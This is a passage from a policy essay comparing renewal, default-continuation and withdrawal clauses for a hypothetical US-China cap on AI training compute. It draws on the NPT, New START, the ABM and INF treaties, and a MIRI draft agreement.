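The leverage argument about the NPT assumed that countries without nuclear weapons were giving something up and that the nuclear powers needed their votes to keep the treaty. A worldwide compute cap would instead mainly restrain the United States and China, which could already block the agreement by refusing to sign. Most other countries could not train frontier models soon anyway, and the MIRI draft gives them no vote on whether the limits continue.

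An agreement closer to the NPT would let the leading countries continue developing frontier AI while others gave it up in return for some of its benefits. Hatz describes one such plan, *Chips for Peace*, which combines domestic safety rules and shared benefits with restrictions on supplies to countries outside the agreement. Smaller countries could use a renewal vote under that plan to demand more access or stricter safety rules, if the agreement gave them a vote.

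A few of them would gain little influence from a renewal date. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes essential machines for chip factories, and Taiwan is home to TSMC, which makes many of the chips. They can bargain over these supplies at any time.

A renewal deadline would favour whichever of the two leading countries minds a lapse less. Suppose China believes that an unrestricted race could kill everyone, while the United States thinks the danger is small. China would have to offer concessions to keep the agreement alive, while the United States could wait, as it did when it left Putin's New START offer unanswered. The deadline would therefore give the more worried government very little leverage, even if it had accepted the strictest limits.

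### Should the limits continue by default?

Continuing by default protects an agreement when governments are busy, divided or silent. This is a good rule if an accidental lapse would do more harm than an accidental continuation.

The effects of a lapse would probably be harder to reverse for AI restrictions than for New START. After New START lapsed, either government could still reverse a build-up by removing warheads from its missiles. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that AI models spread cheaply once developers release their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Scher and colleagues write that if someone had already trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require more invasive inspections.

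Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that ending the limits would cause a disaster, and a 90 percent chance that keeping them would only delay AI's benefits. Continuing the limits is then the better default if the disaster would be more than nine times as bad as the delay. Someone who thinks human extinction is possible will easily accept that it would be, but someone who expects serious accidents at worst, and thinks AI could soon cure major diseases, may not.

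Whether the limits should expire also depends on their purpose. If governments intend never to allow a certain kind of AI, they have no reason to let the ban lapse. But most of the proposals treat a halt as temporary, until AI can be developed safely, so limits that continued long after that point would also be a failure. If a treaty of this kind continues by default, it needs a workable way to end the limits, which the vetoes in the MIRI draft could obstruct.

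In a hypothetical example that compares three clauses, the United States and China agree to cap AI training at 10²⁴ operations from 1 January 2028, and the first five years end on 31 December 2032.

- Under positive renewal, the cap ends then unless both governments agree to extend it.
- Under negative renewal, it continues for another five years unless both agree to stop it.
- Under unlimited duration, it has no end date. The two can end it together at any time, and either can leave on 12 months' notice.

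A government can withdraw on its own only under the unlimited version. The table shows the position on 1 January 2033, assuming nobody has given notice before the last day.

| Clause | Both agree that it is safe to resume | One wants to resume, the other does not | One proposes keeping the cap, the other does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive renewal | No cap | No cap | No cap |
| Negative renewal | No cap, if they formally stop it in time | Cap until the end of 2037 | Cap until the end of 2037 |
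| Unlimited, with withdrawal | No cap, if they formally end it | Cap, for 12 more months if one gives notice on the last day | Cap, with no end date |

The choice of clause hardly matters when both governments think it is safe to resume. Under positive renewal, the cap would also end if the governments quarreled or a letter went unanswered, so its end would not show whether AI had become safer. A government that wants to resume would have to wait longest under negative renewal, which would bind it for five more years, whereas it could leave the unlimited agreement after one. But if either government alone could stop a negative renewal, a disagreement would end the cap at once.

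The table's label "cap" also doesn't show how much the limit would have weakened. At the sixfold rate, the limit in force on 1 January 2033 would allow about 7,800 times as much effective compute as on the day it began. If the cap continued by default, the permitted number of operations would stay the same, but keeping the cap equally strict would require repeated decisions to lower that number.

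The MIRI draft only partly addresses this. The head of its technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Emergency cuts therefore need positive renewal, even though the agreement itself continues by default. Negotiators could instead schedule regular cuts that take effect unless both governments stop them.

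### Leaving an unlimited agreement

A government could leave an AI agreement of unlimited duration, much as the United States left the ABM and INF treaties, if it wanted what the agreement banned and accepted the political consequences.

Scher argues that nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its rivals, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would destroy everyone, including the country that built it. A government that firmly believed this would have little reason to leave a treaty restricting AI. But Scher notes that people do not yet agree that AI is dangerous, and governments change. A later government might think its own engineers had solved the problem, or fear that a rival was secretly ahead.

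Leaving an AI agreement could also have faster effects than the American exit from the ABM Treaty, which had led to only a few dozen interceptors after 16 years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft lets countries keep their chips, so a country that broke out might leave the others little time to stop it. If the parties destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but they would also lose the use of existing AI. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows about tenfold in a year, so a country that returned to unrestricted development could change the situation before the others agreed on a response.

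Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that the nuclear analogy may exaggerate how quickly superintelligence would have effects. If a country needed years to turn better AI into military or economic power, other countries would have more time to react. But they could not safely count on that extra time when choosing a notice period, because the effects might come quickly.

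An AI agreement would also be more fragile than the NPT, which survived North Korea's departure. If either the United States or China left, the other would have little reason to keep its own limits.
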